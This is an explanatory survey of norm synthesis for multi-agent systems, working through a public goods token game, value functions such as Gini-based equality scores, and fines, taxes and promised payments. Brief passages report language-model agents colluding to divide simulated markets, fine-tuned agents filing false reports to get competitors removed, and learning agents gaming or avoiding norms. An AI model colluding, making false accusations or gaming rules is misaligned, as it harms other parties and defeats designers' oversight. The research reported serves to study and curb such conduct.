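# Designing norms that steer multi-agent systems toward chosen values

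## What it means to design norms for a chosen value

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment, where what one agent does changes what the others can achieve. The agents may be warehouse robots, trading programs, language-model assistants or people. There is usually a designer, a person or body that runs the environment and cares how things turn out for the whole group, such as the owner of the warehouse. Designers often cannot reprogram the agents, but they can change the rules the agents act under. A norm is a rule the designer imposes to forbid, require, tax or reward some behaviour. The norms in force, with every rate and fine fixed, form a norm set (called a "normative system" in much of the literature). Norm synthesis is the automated search for a norm set under which the agents' interaction leads to outcomes that score well on a value the designer has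 chosen, such as equality or safety.

### A game with four players

Suppose four players each hold 10 tokens. Every player decides, without consulting the others, how many tokens to put into a shared pool, and keeps the rest. An organiser then multiplies the pool by 1.6 and pays it out in four equal shares, regardless of who put in what. Economists call this a public goods game. A player who contributes c tokens finishes with

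(10 − c) + 0.4 × (total tokens in the pool),

where 0.4 is the multiplier of 1.6 divided by four players. If players contribute either everything or nothing, there are five cases:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

The group earns the most when everyone contributes. But if a lone free rider keeps their 10 tokens and still collects a share of the pool, they get 22 while the other three get 12 each.

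A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because any one player can raise their payoff from 16 to 22 by withholding. Zero contribution is an equilibrium, because a player who contributes alone drops from 10 to 4. Withholding is also the better choice whatever the others do. A player gives up 1 for each token contributed and gets back 0.4, so withholding all ten tokens earns 6 more. Four players who each reason correctly about their own tokens therefore end up with 10 apiece, although all four would prefer 16.

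Suppose the designer wants the group to reach 64 tokens and publishes a rule that everyone must contribute. The rule changes none of the payoffs in the table, so a player who cares only about tokens still withholds. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat getting agents to comply as a separate problem from deciding what the norm should be. Experiments with language models support this view. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared three regimes in simulated markets where the agents could collude by dividing the market among themselves: no governance, a prohibition in the agents' prompts, and rules that the system enforced as it ran. Enforcement reduced collusion relative to both alternatives. According to *A Society of Researchers* (2026), severe collusion in these markets fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% under enforcement, while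 the prompt-only prohibition brought no reliable improvement.

The equilibrium predicts how agents that pursue their own payoff will behave, and real agents only partly fit it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had people play the same game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and the same return of 0.4 per token. By the tenth and last period, between 53% and 75% of them contributed nothing, roughly as the theory predicts. Then they let players pay to punish one another. Selfish players should never spend money on punishment, so the option should have made no difference. But in the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the final period.

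Language models vary just as much. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of the game with seven agents, 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6, in which agents could choose each round whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Newer models have replaced both, so the levels are of little use now, but identical rules produced very different outcomes depending on the model. The game remains a standard test. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses it with a multiplier of 5 and a return of 0.5 per token, so agents still earn more by keeping their tokens.

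### The general problem

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, describe the designer's task in terms that fit almost any system. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, which in the game means how many tokens each player holds. A joint action combines everyone's choices at one step and moves the system to its next state. A series of these steps is a path, and its last state is the outcome. Norms restrict which paths the system can take or make some of them more attractive. A value function f scores each state from −1, if the state strongly opposes the value, to +1, if it strongly promotes it.

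The alignment of a norm set N is then the expected score of the outcomes reached under it:

alignment(N) = E[ f(outcome under N) ]

The E stands for an average over chance, since agents' choices and plain luck differ from run to run. In practice the designer simulates many runs and takes the mean. The designer's problem is to find

N* = arg max alignment(N),

that is, the norm set with the highest alignment among all those under consideration.

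In the game, we can take the value to be the group's total wealth and score an outcome as (total − 52) / 12, which gives −1 at 40 tokens and +1 at 64. Without norms, players who maximise their own tokens finish with a total of 40 tokens, so the empty norm set has an alignment of −1. A norm set that gets all four players to contribute has an alignment of +1. If a norm set gets all four to contribute in three runs out of four, and one player free rides in the other run, its alignment is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

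If the chosen value is equality instead, ten tokens each is as equal as sixteen each. A designer who scores outcomes on equality alone therefore has no reason to prefer full contribution or to impose any norm on these players.

The form of the norms also limits what any search can find. In *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), Huang, Ruan and colleagues define a norm set as a list of the joint actions it forbids in each state, and require that it always leave the agents something to do. They describe a producer who can serve one customer at a time and two customers who keep asking for the same good. If a fixed norm set bans serving one of the customers, that customer is never served, and if it bans neither, the producer is free to ignore either of them forever. No fixed norm set can therefore guarantee that both get served, but one that keeps track of whose turn it is can.

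### Imposed norms and conventions

In everyday speech, a norm is often a practice nobody decreed, such as queuing. Researchers call this a convention, meaning a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population as its members adapt to one another. The groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment developed a convention when they converged on full contribution, although the experimenters had supplied the punishments that sustained it.

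In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) argue for letting norms emerge. They argue that a central authority is a single point of failure, and critics of centralised schemes object that they assume an all-knowing authority. In their simulated traffic intersection, each agent starts out neutral towards an action that could cause a conflict, and learns from experience until it treats the action as obligatory or prohibited.

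These are fair objections to central design, but emergent norms also have problems. Mashayekhi and colleagues point out that a right-of-way convention can keep one driver waiting indefinitely while heavy traffic flows the other way. They addressed this by giving the agents an aversion to inequity, a kind of guilt, which a designer can do only with access to how the agents make decisions. A convention can also be very stable yet undesirable, as when everyone in the token game keeps their tokens. Norm synthesis deals with imposed norms, and conventions matter to it mainly as part of the behaviour that a designer has to anticipate.

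### Norms that agents can and cannot break

Agents may or may not be able to disobey an imposed norm. They cannot break a regimented norm, because the designer has made the forbidden action unavailable. In the game, the organiser would collect all 40 tokens before the players could touch them. A sanctioned norm leaves the action available but attaches a penalty to it. Players may keep their tokens, but they risk a fine, which has to outweigh the 6 tokens they gain by withholding. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case of a sanctioned norm, in which detection is certain, but this holds only if the penalty is also large enough to deter violations.

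Regimentation is often technically possible in software, and where it is, it looks like the obvious choice. Grossi and colleagues note the usual view that it makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient. Some norms cannot be regimented at all, such as the duty to return a library book within two weeks. Others can be regimented only crudely. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a norm against throwing a six. The system can prevent a six in advance only by banning dice throws altogether, unless it can undo a throw afterwards.

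Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents should sometimes break norms. They say designers can write constraints that cover every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. A driverless taxi with a passenger in a medical emergency may have good reason to exceed the speed limit, but it couldn't if the limit were regimented, meaning impossible to violate. Violations can also help designers find bad norms. If agents keep disobeying a norm and can explain why, the norm may be a bad one, and a designer who has made disobedience impossible will never find out. These are strong arguments against regimenting every norm, though they are weaker where a single violation would do irreparable harm.

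### Why work on the rules and leave the agents alone

The most direct way to get agents to respect a value is to build it into their reasoning. Researchers have tried this, and Montes and Sierra grant that such agents are transparent and easy to explain. But this approach requires complete access to the agents' inner workings, which a platform's host doesn't have when other people develop the agents.

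In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a Stanford project to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Nobody wanted to reprogram all the robots each time one joined or left, and having the robots negotiate every encounter would have overwhelmed them. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path avoids head-on collisions without negotiation, and each programmer can rely on it without knowing anything about the other robots.

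Work on language-model agents has revived the same reasoning. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) both argue that the alignment of a population of agents depends on the rules of their interaction as well as on the individual models. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) provides experimental evidence that changing these rules can alter collective outcomes even when the agents' preferences, payoff instructions and identities stay the same.

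However, rules that work from outside an agent can by themselves secure only its compliance. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose behaviour complies with collective norms from one whose own values are compatible with them. An agent that complies without agreeing may look for ways around the norms, which Alcaraz (2026) calls norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. An agent that learns by trial and error can end up gaming the norms in ways the designer never intended.

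### A short history

Research on designed norms began with robots and traffic. In 1992 a preliminary report by Shoham and Tennenholtz, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, addressed the automatic design of "social laws", and their 1995 paper applied the idea to robots travelling to changing destinations on a square grid. If the robots cannot see one another, a law can send them all along one snaking route through every cell. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to tour the entire grid to reach the cell next door. If robots can see one cell ahead, a better law sets up one-way lanes with first come, first served at the junctions, which allows nearly optimal paths. Shoham and Tennenholtz added that a ban on all motion would also prevent collisions, so a useful law must leave agents able to reach their goals. They proved that finding such a law is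 computationally hard in general.

This early theory assumed that agents would obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when different people design the agents, it may be irrational for an agent to follow some laws, just as it is irrational to contribute in the token game. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) later combined the study of norms with mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs games so that self-interested players reach good results.

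In the 2010s researchers also began to study norms that change while a system runs. Montes and Sierra trace this approach, called online synthesis, to work by Morales and colleagues in 2013, which refined the rules of an open system during operation, and to a 2018 successor that added guarantees of evolutionary stability, meaning roughly that agents have no incentive to abandon the norms over time. Until then, the aim was nearly always coordination. Explicit moral values entered the field around 2018, when Serramià and colleagues began choosing norms by the values they support. Their method requires as input how far each norm supports each value. Montes and Sierra object that nobody can know this without examining the norm's outcomes, so they score those instead.

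### The steps of the task

First, someone has to define a value such as equality or welfare as a function of the system's state. As the token game shows, the choice of function can determine whether there is a problem to fix. Next, the designer picks an instrument, such as a compulsory contribution or a fine for withholding, and decides which quantities can be adjusted. Those quantities define the space of candidate norm sets. A search over that space then predicts, by simulation or another method, how the agents behave under each candidate and keeps the candidates that score well.

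Even when a set of norms scores high, the designer should check which norms produce the result and what happens to values that the search ignored. Another question is whether anyone can prove that self-interested agents will comply, or that no better norm set exists, and how much computation the proof would take.

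## Turning a value into a number that can be maximised

A computer cannot search for norms that promote equality until someone has specified what equality means in that system. Montes and Sierra give the examples of tax policy, where it may mean redistributing wealth, and a household, where it may mean partners splitting the chores evenly. They follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as abstract beliefs that hold across situations and serve as standards for judging those situations. In a particular setting, a value becomes a concrete goal, and the value function measures how close a state of the system is to that goal.

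To build the function, the designer first picks the features of the state that matter to the value. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, use the example of equality between men and women. Equal salaries and equal parental leave are relevant to it, but the fact that engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not. The designer then turns these features into a formula and rescales the result to run from −1 to +1, so that scores on different values can be compared. Montes and Sierra leave all of this to the designer, and the agents have no say in what the value means.

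### Equality and fairness in a taxed society

Montes and Sierra's running example is a simulated society of 200 agents, who each start with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. In each round the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is returned to them. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying and owe a fine on top of the tax if the authorities catch them.

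For equality, they use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one member of a large group owns everything. For n agents with wealths x₁ to xₙ,

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2 × n² × average wealth)

equality score = 1 − 2G

If four agents have wealths of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the six pairs differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which adds up to 100. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 200. The average wealth is 25, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800. The Gini index is therefore 0.25 and the equality score is 0.5. If one of the four owned everything, the index would be 0.75 and the score −0.5, so a group this small can never reach the minimum score of −1.

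Fairness, in this model, means that evaders should end up poor. Montes and Sierra rank the agents by wealth, split them into five equal groups and compute

fairness score = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

If seven of the ten evaders finish in the poorest fifth, the score is 0.4.

Montes and Sierra estimate the alignment of a norm set by averaging the final scores of 500 simulated runs of ten rounds each. This average can be high even if a few runs end disastrously. For example, a norm set that scores +1 in 99 runs out of 100 and −1 in the other has an alignment of 0.98, which is higher than that of a norm set that always scores 0.97.

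A norm set's score is more informative when compared with a do-nothing baseline than with zero. Montes and Sierra scored a norm set with no taxes, detection or fines, which leaves the society exactly as it started, and got 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness. Both figures follow from the starting conditions. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of one third, which gives an equality score of one third. When evaders are scattered at random, a fifth of them are in the poorest fifth of the society, which gives a fairness score of −0.6. The fairness scale therefore rates a society as strongly unfair even when evaders do no better or worse than anyone else.

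### How a high score can go wrong

Both formulas are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for the value, and a norm set can score well on a proxy while serving the value poorly. The Gini-based score is perfect when everyone is equally poor. In the token game, when three players contribute and one free rides, they finish with 12, 12, 12 and 22 tokens, and the equality score is 0.74. When nobody contributes, they all finish with 10, so every player is worse off, but the score rises to 1. Scoring the wealth of the poorest player instead would reverse the ranking of these two outcomes.

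The simulated society had similar problems. Under the norms that Montes and Sierra's search found best for equality, wealth ended up in a very narrow band, but most evaders became the richest agents in the population. The norms that were best for fairness pushed the evaders to the bottom but impoverished many law-abiding agents, most of whom finished in the lower half of the wealth range. The fairness formula depends only on where the evaders end up, so harm to everyone else doesn't lower the score. An evader who was poor from the start and never got caught also raises the score.

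The search worked in these cases, and a better one would only have found more extreme versions of the same outcomes. The remedy is either to change the formula or to score several values together, which requires a rule for combining them.

### The final state or the whole path

Montes and Sierra score only the last state of each run, but they note that a designer could instead score every state along the way and take the average or the minimum. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, show why this matters by comparing two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. In the sequential plan, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B does. In the parallel plan, both countries get 10,000 a month for four months. Applying the equality score to the doses each country has received so far gives these results:

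| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A designer who looks only at month 4 sees no difference between the plans, although country B goes two months without a dose under the sequential plan.

Scoring the final state is reasonable when the end result is what matters and the earlier rounds are only the system settling down. The average is better for things people need all the time, such as clean air, but it lets good months make up for bad ones. Scoring the worst moment prevents this, which makes sense for safety because a later recovery doesn't undo an injury, but it gives the same score to a run with one bad month and a run with twelve equally bad months.

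None of these scores record who was ahead. If country B went first in the next vaccination campaign, many people would call the two countries even, but a month-by-month equality score would penalise both campaigns. Alamdari and colleagues suggest first adding up how far each party is above or below the mean over time, then combining these totals across parties. Under the sequential plan, country A is ahead of the mean by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 doses, a total of 40,000, and a mirror-image campaign would bring that total back to zero. The designer can also choose when to check, such as every month or after every million doses. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, aimed to have countries progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

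Scoring simulated runs after they finish is easy, since the designer can record them. Acting fairly during a run is harder, because the agent must remember what has happened so far. According to *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), perfect recall can make learning infeasible when runs are long. The paper proposes giving older events less weight, which keeps the memory at a fixed size however long the run lasts.

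### Scoring changes instead of states

Sierra and colleagues score the steps between states. For a given agent and value, the preference Prf(s, s′) runs from −1 to +1 and measures how much better or worse the agent considers state s′ than state s. The alignment of a norm is the average preference over all the steps the system could take under it:

alignment = (sum of Prf over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

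There are usually too many paths to list, so they suggest sampling some at random and cutting them to a fixed length. *Value Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* uses the same definition. The measure needs only comparisons between states, and a norm does not score higher just because the society was already in a good state.

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, apply a nearly identical measure to a driverless car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. If the car must always drive slowly, it stays in the safe state, and the norm scores 0 for safety because nothing changes. If the car may drive fast when safe, it can move from safe to unsafe, which scores −0.2, and then to an accident, which scores −0.4. This second norm averages about −0.22 over four possible paths. The measure ranks the two norms correctly, but perfect safety scores only 0.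 A norm that kept the car permanently wrecked would also score 0, since its state would never change. A designer can therefore use the measure to compare two norms from the same starting point, but not to judge whether either is good.

When the two norms share a starting point, scoring steps often gives the same ranking as scoring final states. Suppose the preference is half the difference between the value function's scores, so that Prf(s, s′) = (f(s′) − f(s)) / 2. When we sum this along a path, the scores of the intermediate states cancel, leaving (f(last state) − f(first state)) / 2. If all runs have the same length and starting conditions, the average step score ranks norm sets exactly as the average final-state score does. The rankings can differ if, for instance, agents mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain.

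How the formula weights paths may matter more. Sierra and colleagues' basic version counts every path equally, so a freak accident weighs as much as an ordinary trip. They acknowledge this and suggest giving improbable paths less weight where the probabilities are known. Montes and Sierra's expectation does so automatically, because likely paths turn up more often in simulation. Both approaches score norms by their results. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* instead describes functions that directly specify how far each norm promotes a value.

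### Learning value functions from people's choices

A designer who doesn't trust their own formula can try to infer one from the choices people make. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, using survey data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains).

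Their method learns a value function for each of three values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort) that all the travellers share. It also sorts the travellers into groups and learns how much weight each group gives to each value. A route's overall score A for a traveller is the weighted sum of its scores on the three values. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of relating scores to choices, then gives the probability that the traveller prefers route a to route b:

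P(a over b) = exp(A(a)) / (exp(A(a)) + exp(A(b)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%. The algorithm assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict their choices, refits the weights and value functions, and repeats. Occasional random changes keep it from getting stuck in a local optimum.

The model matched 80.7% of the choices with everyone in one group and 84.5% with three groups. About 262 travellers gave almost all the weight to comfort, 88 cared mostly about time, and 38 cared mostly about cost. The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, yet business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group.

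These groups look plausible, though they depend on several of the researchers' own decisions. The researchers chose and defined the three values, counting a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. They generated the comparisons on each value from these definitions, without asking the travellers. The learned value functions reproduced the comparisons perfectly, which shows that the method can learn a definition, but not that the travellers would agree with it. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both counts, the model could rate either one as more comfortable. The researchers suspect that this freedom is why the single-group model put nearly all its weight on comfort. Some of the 262 "comfort" travellers may therefore have cared about something else. The researchers also settled on three groups by judgement, although two groups scored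 better on their own index.

Making the values interpretable reduced accuracy. A model that ignored the value definitions matched 96.4% of the choices, but matched the definitions only about half the time, no better than guessing.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to sequences of decisions. The value functions score each step, the scores add up along the path, and agents compare whole paths, both overall and on each value separately. The researchers tested the method on agents whose true values they knew. In a simulation of 15 firefighters, the learned weights and value functions matched 96.8% of the agents' preferences in test data, against 92.2% for an earlier algorithm. In a simulation of 28 car users, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%.

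The value functions themselves were less reliable in the car world, where they agreed with the agents on 88.3% of comparisons about safety and 74.8% of those about comfort. Norm synthesis that maximises the comfort function, which gets a quarter of comparisons wrong, may well settle on states that score highly for comfort but that the agents would not find comfortable.

Even if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices perfectly, the designer still has to set the zero point. Only differences between scores matter in the model, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, and choices alone cannot show which state is neutral. Both studies also assume that people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends this assumption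 on the practical grounds that people's weights are easier to compare when they refer to the same definitions. According to the train study, the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

### Whose values, and whether preferences reveal them

Sierra and colleagues define alignment relative to an agent, so a norm can be aligned with equality for one person and misaligned for another. Averaging over the group is one way to get a single number. Suppose three people score one norm set at 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6, and all score another at 0.3. Averaging favours the first set, 0.4 to 0.3, but comparing the lowest scores favours the second, 0.3 to −0.6. Barez and Torr point out that the choice between such methods can strongly affect the result. If a railway averaged over the Swiss travellers, the 262 in the comfort group would easily outweigh the 38 who cared about cost.

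Designers can also start from an ethical framework instead of data. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) favour this top-down approach in their survey, *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, because it is more transparent, and they warn that values learned from behaviour can inherit biases in the data. But they say that no unified framework exists, so a top-down designer still has to choose a framework.

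A deeper objection is that preferences are not values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not represent human values adequately, and that the standard theory of rational choice does not address which preferences are morally acceptable. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences mix values with other signals and leave out people's reasons. In the train data, for example, travellers in the cost group had incomes about 9% below average and were less likely to have a car available, so their choices may reflect tight budgets more than any view about what makes a good railway.

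Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by adjusting for biases. This can remove obvious mistakes, but someone has to decide which choices to discard, and that decision can't be based on the preferences themselves. A more promising approach is to ask people about each value directly, as the 2026 method does. People can say which of two trips was safer even if they would rather have taken the other one. This would separate values from budgets and habits, although someone would still have to decide which values to ask about.

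*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that stakeholders negotiate standards suited to the system's social role. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) take a compatible view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers that defines alignment as an ongoing process in which people must interpret abstract values in each context. Even with negotiation, the search still needs a value function, so the stakeholders would have to agree on a formula, look at the outcomes it leads to, and revise it when, for example, the society it scores as most equal turns out to be one where tax evaders are the richest people.

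## Choosing between prohibitions, fines, taxes and payments

Once there is a value function, the designer needs a way to move agents towards the states that score well. The designer can block an action, fine agents who take it, tax it by the unit, or pay agents to do something else. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, give the example of a city that wants fewer cars on a road. It can close the road, which is a regimented norm, or fine the drivers who use it. The four instruments make different demands on the designer:

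| Instrument | What the designer has to know | Power required | Freedom left to agents | Cost when everyone complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regimented prohibition | Which action to block, before it happens | Control of the environment | None over that action | Building and running the block |
| Fine | Who broke the norm, at least some of the time | Collecting from violators | To break the norm and risk the fine | Monitoring |
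| Tax | How much each agent does, and the harm per unit | Collecting from everyone | To do any amount and pay for it | Metering |
| Payment | Who did what | Money and credibility | All of it | The payments, which can be zero |

### How large a fine has to be

Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, model agents that break a norm whenever they expect to earn more by breaking it than by complying. If an agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff, a fine deters it when

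detection probability × fine ≥ gain from breaking the norm.

In the four-player token game, a player who withholds all ten tokens gains 6. If the organiser catches 30% of violators, the fine has to be at least 6 / 0.3 = 20 tokens. At exactly 20 the player is indifferent, so a slightly higher fine is safer.

Agents can't pay more than they have, so large fines can't always make up for rare checks. Under the formula, a fine of 600 would deter players even if the organiser caught only one violator in a hundred. But a player who owns 15 tokens loses at most 15, whatever the official fine is, so no fine deters that player until the detection probability reaches 6 / 15 = 0.4.

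How much a player can pay may also depend on what the others do. Suppose the players have no money outside the game, the fine is 20 tokens and the detection probability is 0.3. A lone free rider finishes with 22 tokens and can pay in full. But if nobody contributes, each player finishes with only 10 tokens and can lose no more than that, so the expected fine is 3 tokens, while contributing alone would cost 6. Nobody contributing is therefore still an equilibrium, even though the fine is large enough to offset a lone free rider's gain. The organiser would have to catch 60% of violators to make contributing the better choice whatever the others do.

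Sanctions don't have to be financial. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, define a sanction as a penalty together with a forced change of state. In their simulation, an agent caught travelling the wrong way along a lane loses some reward and has to turn round. Expulsion works similarly and can deter an agent with no savings, but only if the agent has future earnings to lose, so it deters nobody in the last round of a game.

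Mistaken fines weaken deterrence as well, because an agent that may have to pay either way has less reason to comply. If the organiser fines violators with probability p and compliant players with probability q, the condition becomes

(p − q) × fine ≥ gain from breaking the norm.

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the necessary fine rises from 20 tokens to 30. If p and q are equal, no fine is large enough.

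*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested a system in which language-model agents could report one another for breaking norms, in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Any report, true or false, permanently removed the accused agent. Half the agents were "bad", and some of these ran on models fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, such as insecure code. Although nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports, they filed false ones against competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same models reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by a neighbour reduced their own catch.

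Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its record, with penalties that grew with each false report. Their best mechanism removed as many bad agents as the original one but wrongly removed good agents at half the rate. When agents report one another, the designer doesn't have to monitor them but does have to enforce honest reporting.

### When enforcement is worth its cost

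Fagundes and colleagues measured this cost in their lane simulation, using ten self-interested agents that knew the probability of being caught. Monitoring cost more as the detection probability rose, and the authority also paid to carry out each sanction. The authority's profit, meaning its income from fines minus these costs, was highest at a detection probability of 0.03 and disappeared above roughly 0.09.

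Choosing 0.03 for that reason would be a mistake. Fines bring in money only when agents break the norm, and Fagundes and colleagues warn that such light enforcement may leave many coordination problems unsolved. They suggest looking for a level at which the system can pay for itself while these problems stay below an acceptable maximum. An authority funded by fines has a reason to tolerate violations, so a designer shouldn't measure success by revenue.

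The best level of enforcement also depends on the type of agent. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) compares agents that always comply with agents that comply only when it benefits them, while varying the penalties and the chance of detection. Its framework treats norms as penalties attached to states or as limits on which states agents can reach. It measures how much an agent loses by complying, which a designer needs to know to set a fine.

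In the token game, whether enforcement is worth its cost depends on how many players are self-interested. If checking one player costs 10 tokens and the players have enough savings to pay a fine of 20, the organiser has to check each player 30% of the time, at an average cost of 4 × 10 × 0.3 = 12 tokens a round. If all four players are self-interested, enforcement raises the group's total from 40 to 64, a gain of 24 tokens. If three of them would obey the rule anyway, it raises the total only from 58 to 64, a gain of 6 for the same cost. With two of each kind, the gain equals the cost.

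Weak enforcement can be worse than none. If the organiser cuts detection to 20%, a self-interested player gains 6 tokens by withholding and loses only 4 in expected fines, so they still withhold. In a group of one law-abiding player and three self-interested ones, the law-abiding player contributes and finishes with 4 tokens, while the others get 14 each, or 10 after expected fines. Without the rule, all four would have had 10, so the rule costs the law-abiding player 6 tokens and leaves the others' expected payoff unchanged.

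### Taxes on harmful side effects

A Pigouvian tax sets the charge for each unit of an activity equal to the harm that unit does to others. In the token game, each token a player withholds deprives the other three of 0.4 each, so the tax is 1.2 per token. Withholding a token normally gains a player 0.6, but with the tax the player loses 0.6, so everyone contributes and nobody pays any tax.

A tax of just over 0.6 would have the same effect on these players. The reason to charge 1.2 is that agents often act for different reasons, which the designer may not know. Suppose each token is worth 2 to a player outside the game. The group is better off if this player keeps the tokens, because a contributed token produces only 1.6 in total. Keeping one gains the player 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, which exceeds the tax, so they keep it and pay the tax. If the token were worth 1.5 outside the game, keeping it would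 gain the player only 1.1, so they would contribute it. Both choices are best for the group, and the organiser didn't need to know about either outside use. With a tax of 0.6, the player would keep the token even in the second case, while a strict ban on withholding would force them to contribute it even in the first.

The main difference between a tax and a fine is how the designer sets the amount. A fine is based on what the violator gains, because the aim is to stop the behaviour. A tax is based on what everyone else loses, and agents decide how much of the activity is worth the price. Taxes therefore suit activities that are useful in moderation but harmful in excess, such as driving into a city centre. They are a poor choice when even one occurrence is unacceptable, since the designer can't tell in advance how many agents will pay the tax and carry on.

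Taxes also require the designer to measure every unit of the taxed activity, while occasional checks may be enough for a fine. If agents report their own activity, the designer needs fines to enforce the tax, as in Montes and Sierra's simulated society.

How the organiser uses the revenue also affects the incentive to contribute. If they share it equally among the four players, each gets back a quarter of their own tax, so a tax of 0.6 per token is effectively 0.45. The rate would have to reach 0.8 to remove the gain from withholding. Giving each player's tax to the other three avoids this refund.

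The harm per unit can vary. Catching a fish does more damage when the lake is nearly empty, for example, so the tax rate may have to depend on what has happened before. When the designer cannot work out the harm, an algorithm can learn the rates by trial and error. Some agents, however, have goals that no tax can override.

### Promises that may never cost anything

Some designers can't ban, fine or tax anyone. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outside party that can influence agents only by promising payments, which the agents trust it to make. The paper assumes that this party can see which actions the agents choose. Its only assumption about how the agents choose is that they avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better.

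In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they choose the same provider, it slows down and they get half as much. The interested party wants them to split up, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. In the table, agent 1's payoff comes first:

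| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2's choice | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 3, 3 | 13, 3 |
| Fast | Slow | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Slow | Fast | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Slow | Slow | 2, 2 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, getting 13 instead of 4 or 6 instead of 2. Agent 2 does better with the slow one, getting 4 instead of 3 or 12 instead of 6. They therefore choose different providers, so neither condition for payment is met and the interested party pays nothing.

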